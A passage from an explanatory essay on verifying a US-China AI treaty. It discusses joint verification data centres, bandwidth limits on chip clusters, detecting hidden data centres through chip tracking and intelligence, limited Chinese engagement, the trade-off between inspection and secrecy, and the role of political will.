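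Neither government fully controls the supply chain for the AI chips. Nvidia designs many of them in the United States, and TSMC makes them, mostly in Taiwan. Letting Chinese inspectors watch the whole process would expose trade secrets that keep both companies ahead of competitors. The Oxford scheme partly avoids this problem by recording a data centre's traffic instead of relying on its chips, but the joint facility needs trustworthy chips too.

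Installation would involve many owners. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and say that hundreds or thousands exceed 5 megawatts. Most do little AI work, but inspectors might have to enter a building to find that out.

A cheaper measure could cover some sites sooner. Engineers would arrange the chips in groups of, say, 128 and restrict each group's outside connection to 125 kilobytes a second. That is enough for text answers but far too little for training a large model across many groups. In one method of training, each group handles a few layers of the model and passes on about 5,000 16-bit numbers for every token. The connection would then carry:

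125,000 × 8 / (5,000 × 16) = 12.5 tokens a second

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model at about 2.6 million tokens a second. Under the limit, training would be about 2,000 times slower, even if a cheat compressed the data a hundredfold. Cameras and inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. But the limit might also prevent image and video generation, and new training methods could make it obsolete.

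### Why hidden sites fall to intelligence agencies

The joint facility can check only the records a country sends it. A country cannot easily show inspectors that it has no data centres beyond those it has let them see.

Scher and Thiergart consider a state that spreads 100,000 chips across 20 sites. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and could be inside an ordinary data centre. Even if dividing the work added 30% to the cost, a government could afford it. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so three years later the same computing would need about 1.5 megawatts.

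For this reason, they recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so monitoring them is manageable. But companies sold millions of AI chips before anyone kept an international register, and someone would have to find those.

Intelligence agencies are the obvious candidates because they can look without the other country's consent. Satellites can photograph construction and measure the steady heat of a working data centre. Analysts can search for unexplained electricity use, payments for cooling equipment, or chip designers who have stopped doing public work. None of this is conclusive, since a satellite may not distinguish an AI data centre from another industrial building. An informant inside a foreign ministry might provide conclusive evidence, but a foundation cannot run informants there.

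*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, assumes that agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are. Under the treaty, an international body would coordinate national efforts to move chips out of smaller data centres. The draft also notes that many arms control treaties forbid interference with the other side's monitoring, a rule that an AI treaty could easily copy.

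Outside researchers can still help agencies decide where to look. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could train large models on the seabed, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal the site.

An intelligence agency that finds a hidden site may be unable to prove it publicly without exposing its source. Baker and colleagues list the difficulty of proving such findings to third parties as a main disadvantage of national intelligence. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of comparing a country's declared electricity network with its rival's intelligence inside a privacy-preserving system. Each side would learn whether the two accounts agreed without seeing the other's information. If researchers can make this work, a government could challenge a false declaration without exposing its source.

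### China's missing half

Chinese engineers will need to examine the facility before China trusts it, but participants in the Berkeley workshop noticed that few seem to be preparing to do so. The Oxford report lists no author affiliation in China, and no Chinese ministry, company or foundation appears to have announced funding for treaty verification. Chinese companies may be developing useful technology, such as confidential computing, for commercial reasons.

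Politics may explain part of the gap. Baker and colleagues report that the Chinese government backed away from stricter AI safety proposals amid arguments that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. Researchers who depend on state funding may see little future in studying how to enforce limits on AI.

There is some Chinese engagement to build on, however. Senior Chinese scientists, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, took part in a 2024 dialogue in Venice, which Harack and colleagues cite for highlighting the need for AI verification. The Chinese technology company Huawei has let foreign governments examine its source code at tightly controlled sites, which is close to what a joint facility would require. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, the 2026 paper with Chinese co-authors, advances research cooperation, but it does not show that the Chinese government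 supports or funds the work.

Harack and colleagues want governments to explicitly allow academics from all countries to discuss verification. A foreign foundation could pay for meetings, or for a Chinese laboratory to rebuild and attack a published design. Chinese funding would be more valuable, because officials in Beijing are more likely to believe engineers who work for them.

### Can monitoring be both sufficient and safe?

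Sceptics doubt that rivals can find a level of monitoring that both will accept. Harack and colleagues draw this problem from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, a 2020 article by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also learn how to copy or attack what they see. If their hosts restrict access to prevent this, the inspectors can no longer rule out cheating. For some technologies, there may be no level of access that rules out cheating without exposing the host to these risks.

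Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared they would reveal how his regime protected itself. The treaty banning biological weapons has no formal verification system, in part because effective inspections would have exposed biotechnology companies' trade secrets.

The joint data centre is meant to avoid this choice by releasing the answer without the data. Ordinary inspections should also reveal less than they did in the Cold War, because an inspector walking through a data centre sees mostly racks and cables. Showing a rival what its spies already know reveals nothing new.

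Military computing is harder to verify because its location may be secret. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides inspect a small data centre in a shipping container and then seal it. The army could then move it anywhere while it continued to report electronically. A rival might locate the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and timing when its sensors react. Shielding and less precise sensors might prevent this, but the researchers call the whole idea highly speculative.

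These replies are fairly convincing for civilian data centres, provided the joint facility is secure. Securing it would be hard, because one building would hold both sides' secrets. Even yes-or-no answers can leak information. A thousand carefully chosen questions could in principle reveal 1,000 bits, enough for seven 128-bit encryption keys, so governments would have to limit the number of questions as well as review the software. For AI-enabled weapons, the sceptics are largely right. Harack and colleagues expect verification of these weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious effort.

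### Is political will the real obstacle?

Governments could already verify a good deal if they wanted to. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that greater access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors could count chips, install cameras and, if their hosts allowed it, read the code. No government is offering this access, which suggests that the main obstacle is political. Harack and colleagues agree that AI computing will remain largely unverifiable without political will. On this view, more funding for technology such as network taps will make little difference.

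The history of arms control only partly supports this argument. Governments banned biological weapons without a verification system, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. They agreed to ban chemical weapons only after they had solved verification, which took decades. AI looks more like the chemical case, since a country that secretly broke an agreement might gain a large advantage.

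Technology can also reduce the political will an agreement requires. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty depended partly on equipment that let the United States check missiles leaving a Soviet factory while protecting other secrets. Engineers began developing this equipment years before the treaty. Similarly, a leader who would never let a rival read a model's code might accept a facility that gives only a yes-or-no result.

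Political will can also change much faster than hardware. Baker and colleagues cite the relatively quick international cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the 11 September attacks. An AI disaster could make leaders willing to negotiate within weeks, while even the emergency version of the Oxford scheme would take about a year.

This is a good reason to pay for research and a trial facility now. American and Chinese engineers could run the trial on invented data, so neither country would risk a real secret. The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment is a partial precedent.
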